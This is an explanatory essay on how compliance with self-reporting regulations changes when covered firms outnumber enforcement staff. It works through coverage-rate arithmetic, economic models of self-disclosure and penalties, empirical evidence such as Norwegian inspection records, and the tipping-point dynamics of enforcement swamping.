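# What happens to compliance when covered firms multiply faster than enforcement staff

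## Self-reporting rules and the ratio of covered firms to enforcement staff

Under a self-reporting regime, the agency learns about firms' conduct mainly from the firms' own filings. Income tax works this way, as do many rules on water pollution, workplace safety and financial disclosure. The firm takes the measurements, fills in the form and signs it, and a small public staff reads some of the forms and visits some of the firms. Governments settle for this because they could never post an inspector at every site. Giles (2013), then head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote that federal and state enforcers cannot effectively police millions of regulated facilities.

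There is also an economic case for self-reporting. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that when a firm reports its own violation, the agency doesn't have to find the culprit and prove the case. The saving has a limit. In their example of a speed trap, a police officer would still have to wait at the roadside for other speeding drivers even if one confessed. An agency likewise still needs staff to watch the firms that stay silent or lie. The ratio of covered firms (all firms to which a rule applies, whether or not the agency knows of them) to these staff determines how often anyone checks a filing against the facts.

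### One firm, from permit to penalty

A chemical plant in the United States that wants to discharge treated wastewater into a river must get a permit under the Clean Water Act's National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES). According to *Clean Water Act* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, state officials review the application and set the plant's pollution limits. Where the state does not run the programme, officials of an EPA regional office do this. The permitting agency then knows that the plant exists, where it is and what it may discharge.

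From then on most of the information comes from the plant, which samples its own outflow and files the results, usually every month, in a discharge monitoring report. EPA's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010) lists the conditions that go into every permit. The samples have to be representative, and the plant must keep its records for three years. If it tests a pollutant more often than the permit requires, using an approved method, it must report the extra results too, so it cannot lawfully run ten tests and file only the best one. A knowingly false statement can lead to a fine or prison. The figures go into a national database, where software compares each reported amount with the permit limit and can detect a breach without an official opening the file.

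If a treatment tank fails and the discharge might endanger health or the river, the plant must tell the agency orally within 24 hours of learning of it. Within five days of learning of it, the plant must also explain in writing what happened, how long it lasted, and what it is doing about it. It must include lesser violations in its next monitoring report. Under a separate arrangement, voluntary self-disclosure, a firm can tell the agency of its own violation in return for a lower penalty. EPA's *Clean Water Act (CWA) Compliance Monitoring* encourages livestock operators to use the agency's version of this, the Audit Policy.

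Inspectors come rarely, but the permit obliges the plant to let them in, show them its records and allow them to take their own samples. EPA's guidance recommends, with some exceptions, a comprehensive on-site inspection every two years for "major" facilities, such as a large city treatment works or an industrial plant with highly toxic waste, and an inspection every five years for the rest. If an inspector or the database turns up a violation, the agency can send a notice, order repairs, seek a penalty in its own proceedings or in court, or in some cases bring criminal charges. On average, a breach costs the plant the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

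### What each duty asks of the agency's staff

The plant's permit is a licence, which a firm must obtain before it acts. Licences take a lot of staff time because every application needs a decision. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), applications to the Bureau can also go to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Each makes its own recommendation, and disagreements go up through a dispute procedure. Officials may also check the foreign buyer before granting a licence and the goods after shipment. When applications grow faster than staff, either a queue forms or the reviews get shorter.

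A registration duty requires less of a firm, which only has to tell the agency, usually once, that it exists and falls under the rule. The water programme has a similar arrangement in its general permits, each of which covers many similar sites, such as construction sites with stormwater runoff. An operator files a "notice of intent" to come under the permit. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Electronic Reporting Rule* (2015) moved these notices online, along with other documents. Receiving the notices takes little work, but it takes a great deal to find operators who never filed one, because they are not on any list.

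Under a reporting duty, a firm files at set intervals without waiting for approval. The agency's workload is the number of firms times the number of filings each must make. GAO counted about 335,000 facilities with active water permits in fiscal year 2020, and about 60,000 of them had to monitor their discharges and report the results. If all of those reported monthly, they would file 720,000 reports a year. Software can receive the reports and compare the numbers, but staff still have to follow up on missing reports and find out whether the numbers are true.

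Firms make incident reports, like the plant's 24-hour call, when something happens rather than on a schedule. The agency therefore needs staff who can judge a situation and react within hours. When a firm reports nothing, the agency cannot tell from the silence alone whether the firm had no accidents or hid them. With monthly reports, the agency can at least see when one is missing.

A staff shortage is noticeable under a licensing duty because firms waiting for licences complain. Under the other three duties, filings keep arriving as before, so the shortage may go unnoticed for years.

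### The coverage rate and how it falls

The coverage rate is the share of covered firms that the agency inspects or audits in a year. Its arithmetic is simple:

coverage rate = (staff × checks per person per year) ÷ covered firms

Twenty inspectors who each make 50 checks a year can visit 1,000 firms annually. If the rule covers 4,000 firms, the coverage rate, meaning the share of firms visited each year, is 25 per cent, and a firm can expect a visit about every four years. If the number of covered firms rises to 20,000, the rate falls to 5 per cent, or one visit every twenty years, and the agency would need 100 inspectors to restore the original rate. If the number of firms grows by 20 per cent a year and staffing stays flat, the coverage rate halves in just under four years. If the agency also adds 5 per cent more inspectors each year, the rate takes a little over five years to halve.

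EPA's goals for water permits amount to inspecting 50 per cent of major facilities and 20 per cent of the others each year. Giles (2022), in *Next Generation Compliance*, puts the number of major dischargers at about 7,000, so the goal for major facilities alone requires about 3,500 comprehensive inspections a year.

The formula overstates an agency's coverage in two ways. It assumes that each check goes to a different firm, but inspectors often return to the same suspect firms. Agencies also usually divide by the number of firms they know about. An agency with 1,000 registered firms and 100 inspections will calculate a rate of 10 per cent, but if another 600 firms should have registered and did not, the true rate is 6.25 per cent. The number of checks per person can also change. An agency that replaces site visits with desk reviews will check more firms but learn less about each.

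Three things lower the coverage rate. The first is a broader law, as when legislators or regulators lower a threshold or add products to a list. The Bureau of Industry and Security took over controls on certain firearms in 2020 and has since had to apply much broader restrictions on trade with Russia and China, yet its licensing and rule-writing arm had 217 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 and 218 in 2024. Its enforcement arm grew from 171 to 247. These figures cover workload and posts, not exporters, so they illustrate the pressure on staff but don't give a coverage rate. Those who broaden a law could at least estimate the cost of the extra inspections in advance. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, observes in its toolkit on inspections that many impact assessments instead assume enforcement will more or less happen by itself.

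The second cause is market growth under an unchanged law. More builders start projects, or, where an AI rule applies above a fixed amount of training computation, more developers can afford to exceed that amount. The third cause is a cut in staff. GAO cites EPA Office of Inspector General (2021), which attributed a decline in federal environmental enforcement partly to resource constraints.

All three reduce the number of enforcement staff per covered firm, but the agency ends up overseeing different firms. After a budget cut, it still oversees the old firms, which have permits, routines and compliance officers. Growth brings in firms that have never filed anything and may not know that they should. Evidence on staff cuts is therefore an imperfect guide to the effects of growth.

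### Four failures under one name

"Non-compliance" can mean any of four things, and they leave very different traces.

| What the firm does | What the agency's files show | What it takes to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Never registers or reports | Nothing, or a gap if the agency already knew of the firm | A search beyond the agency's own lists |
| Files late | A gap that later closes | A calendar |
| Files falsely | A compliant firm | An independent measurement |
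| Files truthfully but breaks the rule | A violation | Reading the report, which software can do |

A non-filer is a covered firm that never registers or reports. Looking for non-filers is a separate job from checking the firms on the register. For example, EPA inspectors make two main kinds of visit to large livestock operations, one to check whether a permitted farm is complying with its permit and the other to determine whether a farm has been discharging without a permit it needed.

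The water database automatically flags three types of violation: missed deadlines in a permit's schedule, discharges above the limit, and monitoring reports that have not arrived. A false report triggers none of them if the invented number is below the limit. GAO explains that a report listed as missing may have been filed on time, because the state may have forwarded it with a code that the national system rejects. An agency that works mainly from such a database will tend to spend its time on firms that were late or that honestly reported a breach. Finding firms that lied or never filed takes far more effort, and a stretched staff will be tempted to drop that work first.

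### Why reported compliance and case counts mislead

Reported compliance, the rate shown by firms' own filings, can rise while true compliance falls. In a hypothetical example, a rule covers 1,000 firms, all of which file. Of these, 700 comply, 200 admit a violation and 100 conceal one, so reported compliance is 80 per cent and true compliance is 70 per cent. Some years later the rule covers 2,000 firms. Now 1,000 comply, 150 admit a violation, 350 conceal one and 500 are violators that never file. The filings show 1,350 clean firms out of 1,500, or 90 per cent, but true compliance has dropped to 50 per cent. The reported rate rose because more violators either filed falsely or did not file.

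The reported violation rate can also change when no firm has changed its behaviour. EPA set out to halve the rate of serious violations among facilities with individual water permits. It first calculated a 2018 baseline of 24 per cent, and revised it to 29.4 per cent after correcting for errors in the data. A companion quarterly measure then fell from 20.3 to 16.4 per cent by the end of fiscal year 2020, but GAO could not determine whether plants were polluting less or the data had improved. The rate excluded plants whose permit limits were missing from the database, because the system could not assess their compliance.

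Counting enforcement cases does not solve this problem. In the invented example, suppose the staff can handle 100 cases a year. They bring 100 cases in the early year, when there are 300 violators, and 100 in the later year, when there are 1,000. The count stays the same because it reflects staff capacity. The share of inspections that find a violation is also unreliable, because inspectors go where they expect violations. Giles gives the example of a state that inspects 100 suspect facilities out of 1,000 and finds 25 in violation. The true rate among all 1,000 could lie anywhere between 5 and 90 per cent, she writes. The strict bounds are slightly wider, at 2.5 per cent if the 900 uninspected facilities all comply and 92.5 per cent if none of them does.

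By 2005, EPA's enforcement office regarded noncompliance rates based only on targeted inspections as biased, according to an attachment to an inspector general's report (EPA, 2005). Sixteen years later, the EPA Office of Inspector General still found no noncompliance rates in the agency's annual enforcement reports. The OECD also worries that if an agency's standing depends on how many violations it detects, it benefits when there are plenty to find.

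A reliable compliance rate requires either a random sample of covered firms or data on nearly all of them. Random sampling takes many inspections. When EPA tried it in the early 2000s, it needed 112, 67 and 214 inspections to produce a single figure for each of three narrow sectors, and inspectors had to give up visits to plants they already suspected. Near-complete data are easier to get where every firm must report anyway, but the rate is then only as accurate as the reports.

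### Kinds of evidence

Formal models predict how many firms will comply from what a firm gains and risks by breaking a rule. They can show that an outcome is possible and under what conditions, but not how large the effect is in practice. Randomised experiments can measure the size of the effect. A tax office might randomly choose which firms receive an audit or a warning letter, so that any later difference between the groups must come from the treatment or from chance. Most of these experiments leave the rest of the enforcement system in place, so they measure the effect of one more check better than the effect of a general decline in enforcement. Natural experiments, in which a budget cut or a changed threshold affects some firms and not others, come closer to the question, but something else may have changed at the same time.

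Much of this work comes from outside the field where it might be applied. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Alm and Shimshack, 2014) reads pollution studies alongside tax and workplace-safety studies, partly because tax research has unusually good data and partly because the US workplace-safety agency has powers much like EPA's. Agency records cover whole regimes over many years, but they have all the defects of reported compliance and case counts. For this reason, *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack, 2007), a review for EPA, urged the agency to use statistically valid compliance rates. For the AI rules already in force, outsiders also run field checks, going through the firms a rule covers and looking for the notice or document it requires. These checks do not depend on the agency's files, but they work only for duties that leave public evidence.

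## When reporting a violation pays

A firm that has broken a rule can tell the agency and pay a known fine, or keep quiet and risk a larger one. Economists derived their theory of this choice from a more general theory of why people obey laws.

### Becker's model of the expected penalty

Becker gave the general account in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which treats lawbreaking as an economic decision. People offend if they expect to gain more from the offence than from the best other use of their time and money. If an offence brings a gain of Y, the chance of conviction is p and the fine is f, the offence is worth Y − pf on average. The expected penalty, pf, falls when p falls, unless f rises enough to offset it.

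Someone who cares only about average losses will see no difference between a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of losing $10 million. Because detection is expensive and fines are cheap to collect, Becker concluded that a government facing such people would do best to lower the chance of detection towards zero and raise the fine to match. On that reasoning, an agency could cope with any number of new firms by raising its fines. But Becker doubted that real offenders were indifferent to risk. Judges had long held that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and early estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States suggested the same. In Becker's model, that pattern means that offenders like risk, so a matching increase in the fine does not make up for a lower chance of detection.

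In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of this literature, Heyes (2000) describes a model in which each firm complies if its own cost of complying is no greater than the expected penalty. The compliance rate is therefore the share of firms whose costs meet that condition. A drop in enforcement coverage lowers the expected penalty, and the effect on compliance depends on how costs are distributed across firms. If most firms can comply for very little, the expected penalty can fall a long way before many of them stop complying, but if many firms' costs are just below the penalty, even a small drop will cause many to stop. In practice, compliance depends on the risk that firms believe they face, which many tax experiments have studied.

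### Adding the option to confess

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model by letting violators report themselves. A violator that reports pays a reduced fine r and faces no further action. If it stays silent, the agency inspects it with probability p and imposes the full penalty s if it finds the violation. A violator will report only if r is no more than ps, the expected penalty for silence.

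Any agency that doesn't use self-reporting can save money by keeping its p and s the same and letting violators confess for a fine of exactly ps. Breaking the rule costs a firm the same on average as before, so the same firms break it, but the agency no longer has to inspect those that confess. If 30 per cent of firms violate the rule and report it, the inspection bill falls by 30 per cent.

The other advantage of self-reporting is that it replaces an uncertain penalty with a fixed one. A risk-averse firm would rather pay $200,000 for certain than face a 20 per cent chance of losing $1 million, and it might even pay $220,000 to avoid the uncertainty. The agency can therefore charge somewhat more than the expected penalty and still receive reports.

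Malik (1993) independently used a more complicated model in which pollution depends partly on chance, inspectors make mistakes, and punishing a firm costs the government something. According to Heyes's summary, self-reporting lets the agency audit firms less often but requires it to punish them more often, presumably because every confession leads to a sanction. Whether society gains overall depends partly on the relative cost of audits and sanctions.

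In both models, firms report violations because they might otherwise be caught. If the probability of detection, p, is zero, nobody will pay anything to confess, and Kaplow and Shavell show that the best scheme always includes some inspections. When offences differ in gravity, they find that the agency should most often inspect firms that report no violation, and should not inspect those that admit to the worst offence. An agency that starts with the breaches in its database does the opposite.

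Low coverage also reduces the saving from each confession. In the working-paper version of their article, Kaplow and Shavell (1991) allow for the cost of collecting each payment. Suppose an inspection costs $10,000 and handling a confession costs $1,000. At a coverage rate of 40 per cent, each confession saves the agency an average of $4,000 in inspection costs and adds $600 in handling costs, because the agency would have caught and billed some of these firms anyway. At 5 per cent, it saves $500 and adds $950. Electronic filing may bring the handling cost well below $1,000, but the saving on inspections still shrinks as the coverage rate falls.

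According to Kaplow and Shavell, some violators don't report themselves because they expect little punishment if they stay silent, and others because they don't know they have broken the rule. They add that the reduction in punishment for confessing is often modest even when punishment is far from certain, so the incentive to report is weaker than it could be.

### One agency with 500, 1,000 and 2,000 firms

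A hypothetical agency makes 200 inspections a year, choosing firms at random and never the same one twice. An inspection always detects any violation, and the penalty is $1 million. The firms' annual compliance costs are spread evenly from zero to $400,000.

| Covered firms | Coverage rate | Expected penalty | Firms complying | Firms violating | Violators caught per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
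| 500 | 40% | $400,000 | 500 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 20% | $200,000 | 500 (50%) | 500 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 10% | $100,000 | 500 (25%) | 1,500 | 150 |

The number of complying firms stays at 500, so each firm added beyond that means one more violator. The new violator may be an established firm, because the falling expected penalty also leads some of those to stop complying. The number of complying firms is constant because costs are evenly spread; with a different spread, it would rise or fall. As the number of firms doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the number of violators triples, while the agency's case count rises from 100 to 150.

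With 500 firms, a disclosure fine of $399,000 is low enough to get violators to report. Nearly all the firms comply anyway, but when an equipment breakdown causes a violation, staying silent costs the firm $400,000 on average, which is $1,000 more than reporting. With 1,000 firms, silence costs only $200,000 on average, so no firm reports. To get reports, the agency must cut the disclosure fine below $200,000, and breaking the rule then costs about half what it did with 500 firms. Thinner coverage had already caused this loss of deterrence before the agency cut the fine. With 2,000 firms, the disclosure fine would have to drop below $100,000.

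The agency can recover some of this by using the inspections it saves on firms that don't report. Suppose it oversees 1,000 firms, sets the disclosure fine at $199,000, and every violator reports. Just under 500 firms then report nothing, so its 200 inspections cover 40 per cent of them, and hiding a violation would again cost about $400,000 on average. The agency could then raise the disclosure fine to $280,000, and 700 firms would comply instead of 500. With 2,000 firms, the same approach could raise compliance to half at most, compared with a quarter without it. This works only as long as violators expect one another to report. If none reported, coverage in the 1,000-firm case would fall back to 20 per cent, and no firm would pay $280,000 to avoid an expected loss of $200,000.

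### Why larger fines are only a partial remedy

The agency could restore an expected penalty of $400,000 by raising the penalty itself to $2 million with 1,000 firms and $4 million with 2,000. This option appeals to legislators because they can do it without hiring anyone.

However, a fine can't take more than a firm owns, so in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis deterrence falls short wherever the violator's wealth is too low. For a firm with $1 million in assets and a 10 per cent chance of inspection, the expected penalty is $100,000 whether the statutory fine is $1 million or $4 million. Large companies can deliberately limit what a fine can take. Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins (1992) that American corporations place their riskiest activities in subsidiaries with few assets. If growth brings in mostly young, small firms, more and more of them will own too little to pay a fine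 large enough to deter them.

Politics and the courts can also limit large penalties. Harrington (1988), whom Heyes quotes, thought that severe but rarely used penalties "might seem capricious and unfair", and many statutes cap penalties. A firm facing a $4 million penalty has more reason to hire good lawyers than one facing $1 million. William Reilly, as head of EPA, said that opponents took four out of every five of his decisions to court. Nowell and Shogren (1994) modelled firms that can spend money on fighting enforcement, and found that a higher fine could increase illegal dumping because it gives firms more reason to fight.

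Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose that in the 1,000-firm case they miss 20 per cent of violations and wrongly find one at 10 per cent of the compliant firms they visit. A violator then expects to lose $160,000 and a compliant firm $20,000. Complying therefore reduces a firm's expected loss by only $140,000, and the compliance rate drops from 50 to 35 per cent. Doubling the penalty would restore much of the deterrence, but it would also double the expected loss for compliant firms.

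Firms can also spend money to make themselves harder to inspect. In *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, Heyes (1994) describes plants that add clean but useless sections so that inspectors are less likely to find the dirty one, and plants that buy surrounding land to keep remote sensors at a distance. In the paper's model, stiffer penalties or more frequent inspections can encourage this so much that pollution gets worse. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect because they make concealment less effective. This is a problem for a stretched agency, which will be inclined to make its inspections quicker.

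A firm deciding whether to report its own violation compares the fine for confessing with the expected penalty for concealment, so raising both together may gain nothing. Livernois and McKenna, in *Truth or Consequences?* (1996), found that under plausible conditions a lower fine for the violation itself produces more compliance. In their model, a firm's pollution-control equipment sometimes stops working, and a firm that reports this must also get it running again. If the fine for admitting the breakdown is too high, firms say nothing and leave the equipment off. An agency needs a wide gap between the two penalties, which is hard to maintain when inspections are rare unless the fine for an admitted violation is very low.

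### Harrington's puzzle

If expected penalties mattered as much as the model implies, a lot of environmental law would hardly work. Harrington pointed out that American regulators in the late 1970s and early 1980s inspected most polluters infrequently and rarely fined those they caught, yet people thought the polluters complied much of the time. In an average year, Connecticut officials issued notices for about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, or less than $6 per known violation. If firms comply anyway, growth in their numbers should matter much less than the 200-inspection example suggests.

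Theorists responded with several explanations that still assume firms are self-interested. Harrington proposed that an agency can treat recent violators more harshly, which gives them a reason to earn their way back to lenient treatment. Cason and Gangadharan tested this in a laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (2006) and found that participants' behaviour changed less sharply than the model predicts. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing* (1999), proposed that the agency bargain with the firm. If a firm must follow two rules that each cost $15,000 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is $10,000, it will break both. If the agency agrees to overlook one violation when the firm obeys the other rule, the firm spends $15,000 on compliance instead of $20,000 on fines, and compliance rises from zero to half.

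Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, asked instead whether there was a puzzle to explain. They used the Norwegian Pollution Control Authority's inspection records from 1992 to 2002 for 794 firms with pollution permits, along with annual self-reports from 304 firms. At first sight, Norway had Harrington's puzzle too. The authority inspected the self-reporting firms once every 27 months on average and considered prosecution after only about 3 per cent of inspections, yet persistent serious violations were rare.

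Minor violations, however, were common. From 1997 on, inspectors found at least one violation in 79 per cent of inspections and a major one in 12 per cent. The firms' own reports showed violations 57 per cent of the time. The authority usually responded to a violation found at inspection with a warning letter that set a deadline, and it took no further action if the firm corrected the problem. A firm that ignored the warning could face recurring fines, loss of its permit or prosecution, and nearly every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. One manufacturer accepted a fine of more than half a million euros for releasing mercury into a fjord. Of the firms that received one of the two worst recommendations from an inspector, 76 per cent received one of the two best at the next inspection. Nyborg and Telle conclude that firms committed violations that carried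 small penalties and avoided, or quickly corrected, those that could lead to large ones, much as Becker's model would predict.

The authority visited suspected violators more often than others and counted missing paperwork and poor internal routines as violations, so the 79 per cent figure does not mean that four firms in five polluted illegally. Nyborg and Telle also lacked data on each firm's compliance costs, which a strict test of the model would require. Their criticism of the earlier evidence is harder to dismiss. They traced the claim of high compliance through the literature and found that many papers relied on Harrington or on Harrington's sources, some of which reported widespread violations. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006), the published version of their work, calls the puzzle a hypothesis rather than an established fact.

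An early American estimate reported by Heyes found that 65 per cent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11 per cent of the time. This suggests that both sides could be describing the same behaviour, which looks like mass violation or fairly good compliance depending on whether one counts firms or days.

Norway's approach also required staff, because a warning deters only if someone checks the firm's reply and can visit again. When an inspector recommended closer attention, the next visit came about eight months sooner than it otherwise would have. If the number of firms grows and the agency's staff doesn't, the agency can keep sending letters, but it will have fewer people for the return visits that give firms a reason to comply.

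### Norms and reputation

Some firms would comply and report honestly even if nobody checked. Heyes notes that when researchers estimate how reporting responds to enforcement, they typically find that some reporting would remain with no enforcement. The reason may be a manager's principles, or employees and customers who won't tolerate cheating. Nyborg and Telle add that firms may fear bad publicity whether or not they are prosecuted.

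If some firms always comply, the compliance rate cannot fall below their share of all firms. In the 200-inspection example, if 30 per cent of 2,000 firms always comply, that makes 600 firms. If the other 1,400 behave as before, a quarter of them comply out of caution, which brings the total to 950 firms, or 47.5 per cent, compared with 25 per cent without the honest firms. This difference may account for a good part of the compliance that puzzled Harrington. But the rate still falls as firms multiply, and the calculation assumes that newcomers are as honest as existing firms. Reputation protects only against violations that somebody discovers.

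Norms may also depend on enforcement, which the simple floor leaves out. Frey (1992) argued that heavy coercion can crowd out people's willingness to do the right thing unprompted, which would count in favour of Norway's warnings. Scholz (1984) argued that people are more likely to comply when those around them do. If so, honest firms are less dependable than they look, because some will stop complying once enough of their competitors have.

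## Why compliance can collapse suddenly

In the 200-inspection example, the agency chose firms at random, so one firm's violation didn't affect another firm's risk. As the number of firms grew, the coverage rate fell gradually, and compliance fell with it. But agencies usually pursue firms that look guilty, and they can handle only a limited number of cases a year. Each new violation therefore slightly lowers the other violators' risk of being sanctioned.

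Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, used the term "enforcement swamping" for the fall in each violator's risk of punishment when violators outnumber the cases an agency can handle. He imagined 1,000 commuters who can pay $10 to park legally or risk a $30 ticket in spaces meant for shoppers. One attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If all 1,000 park illegally, each has a 10 per cent chance of a ticket, which costs $3 on average, so nobody has a reason to pay $10. If they all park legally, a lone offender is sure to get a ticket, which removes the incentive to cheat. Either situation can last indefinitely with the same drivers, fine and attendant. The tipping point between them is 300 violators, where the expected penalty is exactly $10. Beyond that number, violation spreads without any further outside push.

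### 2,500 firms and 200 sanctions

Suppose an agency sees every violation but can punish only 200 a year. Some reporting duties come close to this, because software can flag every missing report but lawyers must handle each case. As before, the penalty is $1 million and firms' compliance costs are spread evenly from zero to $400,000.

If V firms violate, each faces an expected penalty of $200 million ÷ V. Once V is above 500, that is less than $400,000, and the firms with the highest costs stop complying. The share that still complies is 500 ÷ V. With N covered firms, the number of violators holds steady when

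V = N × (1 − 500 ÷ V)

With fewer than 2,000 firms, this equation has no solution, and the only stable outcome is full compliance, where a lone violator would be certain to lose $1 million. With 2,500 firms, full compliance is still stable, but the equation now has two solutions. At about 1,809 violators the industry is stable too. Each violator's expected penalty is about $111,000, and only the 691 firms that can comply for less than that do so. The other solution, about 691 violators, is the tipping point. (The two figures of 691 match only because costs are evenly spread.)

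The table shows two industries of 2,500 firms that start almost alike, assuming that firms judge their risk by what happened the year before.

| Year | Violators, starting from 680 | Violators, starting from 700 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 680 | 700 |
| 2 | 662 | 714 |
| 3 | 611 | 750 |
| 4 | 455 | 833 |
| 5 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 0 | 1,250 |
| 7 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 0 | 1,667 |
| 9 | 0 | 1,750 |

Under swamping, unlike with random inspections, growth may do no visible harm for a long time, because all 2,500 firms can go on complying. But growth makes a collapse possible, and then lowers the share of firms that must break the rule to trigger one. This tipping point is 28 per cent with 2,500 firms, 11 per cent with 5,000, and 5 per cent with 10,000. If 15 per cent of firms break the rule by mistake each year, an industry of 2,500 has 375 violators and stays under control, but an industry of 5,000 has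 750, which is past its tipping point of about 564.

### Accidents and warnings

Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, used mistakes of this kind to explain why agencies so often warn violators before prosecuting them. In their model, the agency checks every firm in every period, but prosecution costs money, and the agency obtains a smaller penalty when it spends less on a case. In their numerical example, 1,000 firms can each comply for $20,000. The agency has $100,000 for prosecutions, and every dollar it spends on a case brings a penalty of two dollars. The tipping point is ten violators, because the agency can then spend $10,000 on each and the penalty just equals the cost of complying.

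All the managers intend to comply, but each firm has a 0.8 per cent chance each year of failing to, perhaps because a subordinate neglects a procedure. On average, eight firms violate each year, and there is an 18 per cent chance that more than ten do. If that happens, the penalty drops below $20,000, and the next year every firm violates on purpose. The agency has a better than 95 per cent chance of losing control within 15 years.

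Suppose the agency warns violators and prosecutes only those that still haven't complied by the end of the year. A firm has to fail twice before it takes up any of the prosecution budget, and the chance of more than ten firms doing so is practically zero. Firms gain nothing by waiting for the warning, because a firm that complies late must also pay to prove it has complied.

Warnings become more valuable as an industry grows. The tipping point of ten depends on the agency's budget and the firms' costs, so it doesn't change as the number of firms rises. With 2,000 firms, an agency that prosecutes without warning first can expect 16 mistakes a year and would probably lose control immediately, while an agency that warns first can expect one double failure about every eight years.

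These figures assume that warnings cost nothing and that firms err independently. But newcomers who misread the same new rule would break it at the same time. Nyborg and Telle also acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection, rather than prosecution, is the main difficulty. In the model, warnings can prevent a collapse but not reverse one, because once the number of violators has passed the tipping point, firms violate whether or not the agency warns them.

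### A temporary surge

Restoring compliance costs far more than maintaining it. In a version of Nyborg and Telle's example that leaves out mistakes, a budget just above $10,000 keeps all 1,000 firms compliant, and the agency never has to spend it. After a collapse, the agency needs more than $10 million to restore compliance. Legislators might provide the money, but Nyborg and Telle point out that compliance can collapse while the agency waits for them to act.

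In the 2,500-firm example, the agency must be able to punish more than 250 violators a year to remove the bad outcome, but smaller increases in capacity still help. If capacity rises from 200 sanctions to 210, the higher risk directly persuades about 35 violators to comply. This raises the risk for the remaining violators, so more of them comply, and the number of violators settles at 1,750, 59 fewer than before. Casagrande and Spallone (2011), in *An Investigation over the Strategic Implications of Environmental Monitoring*, call the initial response the impact effect and the amplification that follows the magnification effect. They warn that ignoring the second leads to underestimating the benefit of extra monitoring. The number of violators settles at 1,500 with a capacity of 240 sanctions and at 1,250 with 250. With capacity above 250, the number keeps falling until every firm complies.

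The agency needs the extra capacity only until fewer than 691 firms are violating. After that, 200 sanctions a year are enough to restore and maintain full compliance. A smaller surge takes longer and requires more extra sanctions in total. With 260 sanctions a year, the agency needs twelve years and 720 extra sanctions to get below the tipping point, while with 300 it needs four years and 400 extra sanctions.

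Kleiman also preferred a large surge because people notice certainty sooner than they notice a change in the odds. Four attendants would eventually clear the car park, but ten could ticket every car and might clear it in a week. A driver used to a 10 per cent risk who gets a ticket three days running will conclude that something has changed. Kleiman would also announce the surge in advance. If 90 per cent of drivers believed the announcement, the original attendant could ticket all the rest. But if an agency is caught bluffing, people will be less likely to believe its next threat.

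*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* addresses a different problem but has a similar threshold. In its model, a single firm can redesign its violation after each sanction, so the regulator has to detect it all over again. Below a certain level of investment in monitoring, the firm keeps redesigning, and extra monitoring may only add to the regulator's workload.

More enforcement can also backfire when firms choose how badly to break a rule. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) modelled two potential offenders and an authority that can investigate only one and picks whichever looks worse. They found that, in some cases, extra capacity makes both severe offences and full compliance more likely. A small staff pursues the worst offenders and largely ignores moderate ones, but a larger staff reaches moderate offenders too, so they have less to lose by committing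 severe offences. Spending the money on better information about whom to investigate avoids this problem, at least where offenders settle on the lowest stable level of crime.

The paper's main result is that a lower penalty for moderate offences can end a crime wave. If moderate and severe offences both carry the maximum penalty, anyone who intends to offend might as well commit the severe one. During a crime wave, a lower penalty for the moderate offence gives each offender a reason to switch to it, because the fine is smaller and the investigator will probably pursue the other offender. For some offenders, the moderate offence is worthwhile only while someone else is committing a worse one, so the wave can end in no crime. When compliance is already high, however, the lower penalty can tempt people into the moderate offence. An agency swamped by firms that never registered might therefore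 gain by charging late registrants very little, but one with a nearly complete register would have to be more careful.

### One group at a time

An agency that cannot get more staff can still choose where to use the staff it has. Lando and Shavell (2002), in *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, imagined taxpayers who each gain $100 from a false deduction and face a $1,000 penalty if an auditor catches them. If the tax office can audit only 6 per cent of returns and spreads its audits evenly, the expected penalty is $60 and everybody cheats. If it instead announces that it will audit 12 per cent of the half whose surnames begin with A to M, and nobody else, the expected penalty for that half rises to $120 and they stop cheating, while the other half cheat as before.

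Focusing inspections works so well here because every taxpayer gains the same amount by cheating. When firms' compliance costs are spread evenly from low to high, focusing random inspections doesn't increase compliance. With 1,000 firms and 200 inspections, 500 firms comply whether the agency covers all of them or only half. Focusing may even do harm, since some firms outside the chosen half would have complied at very little cost.

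Swamping strengthens the case for focusing enforcement on one group at a time, because a group that complies stops using up sanctions and the agency can move on to the next. Kleiman and Beau Kilmer proved this in *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009) and called the method dynamic concentration. Kleiman illustrates it in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a summary of that work on The Volokh Conspiracy. Al and Bob can each obey a rule for $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty, but the authorities can punish only one of them. If both break the rule, each loses $7.50 on average, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break it. If the authorities announce that they will punish Al first, he obeys to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would then be the only violator and face the same certain penalty, so he obeys too, and nobody is punished.

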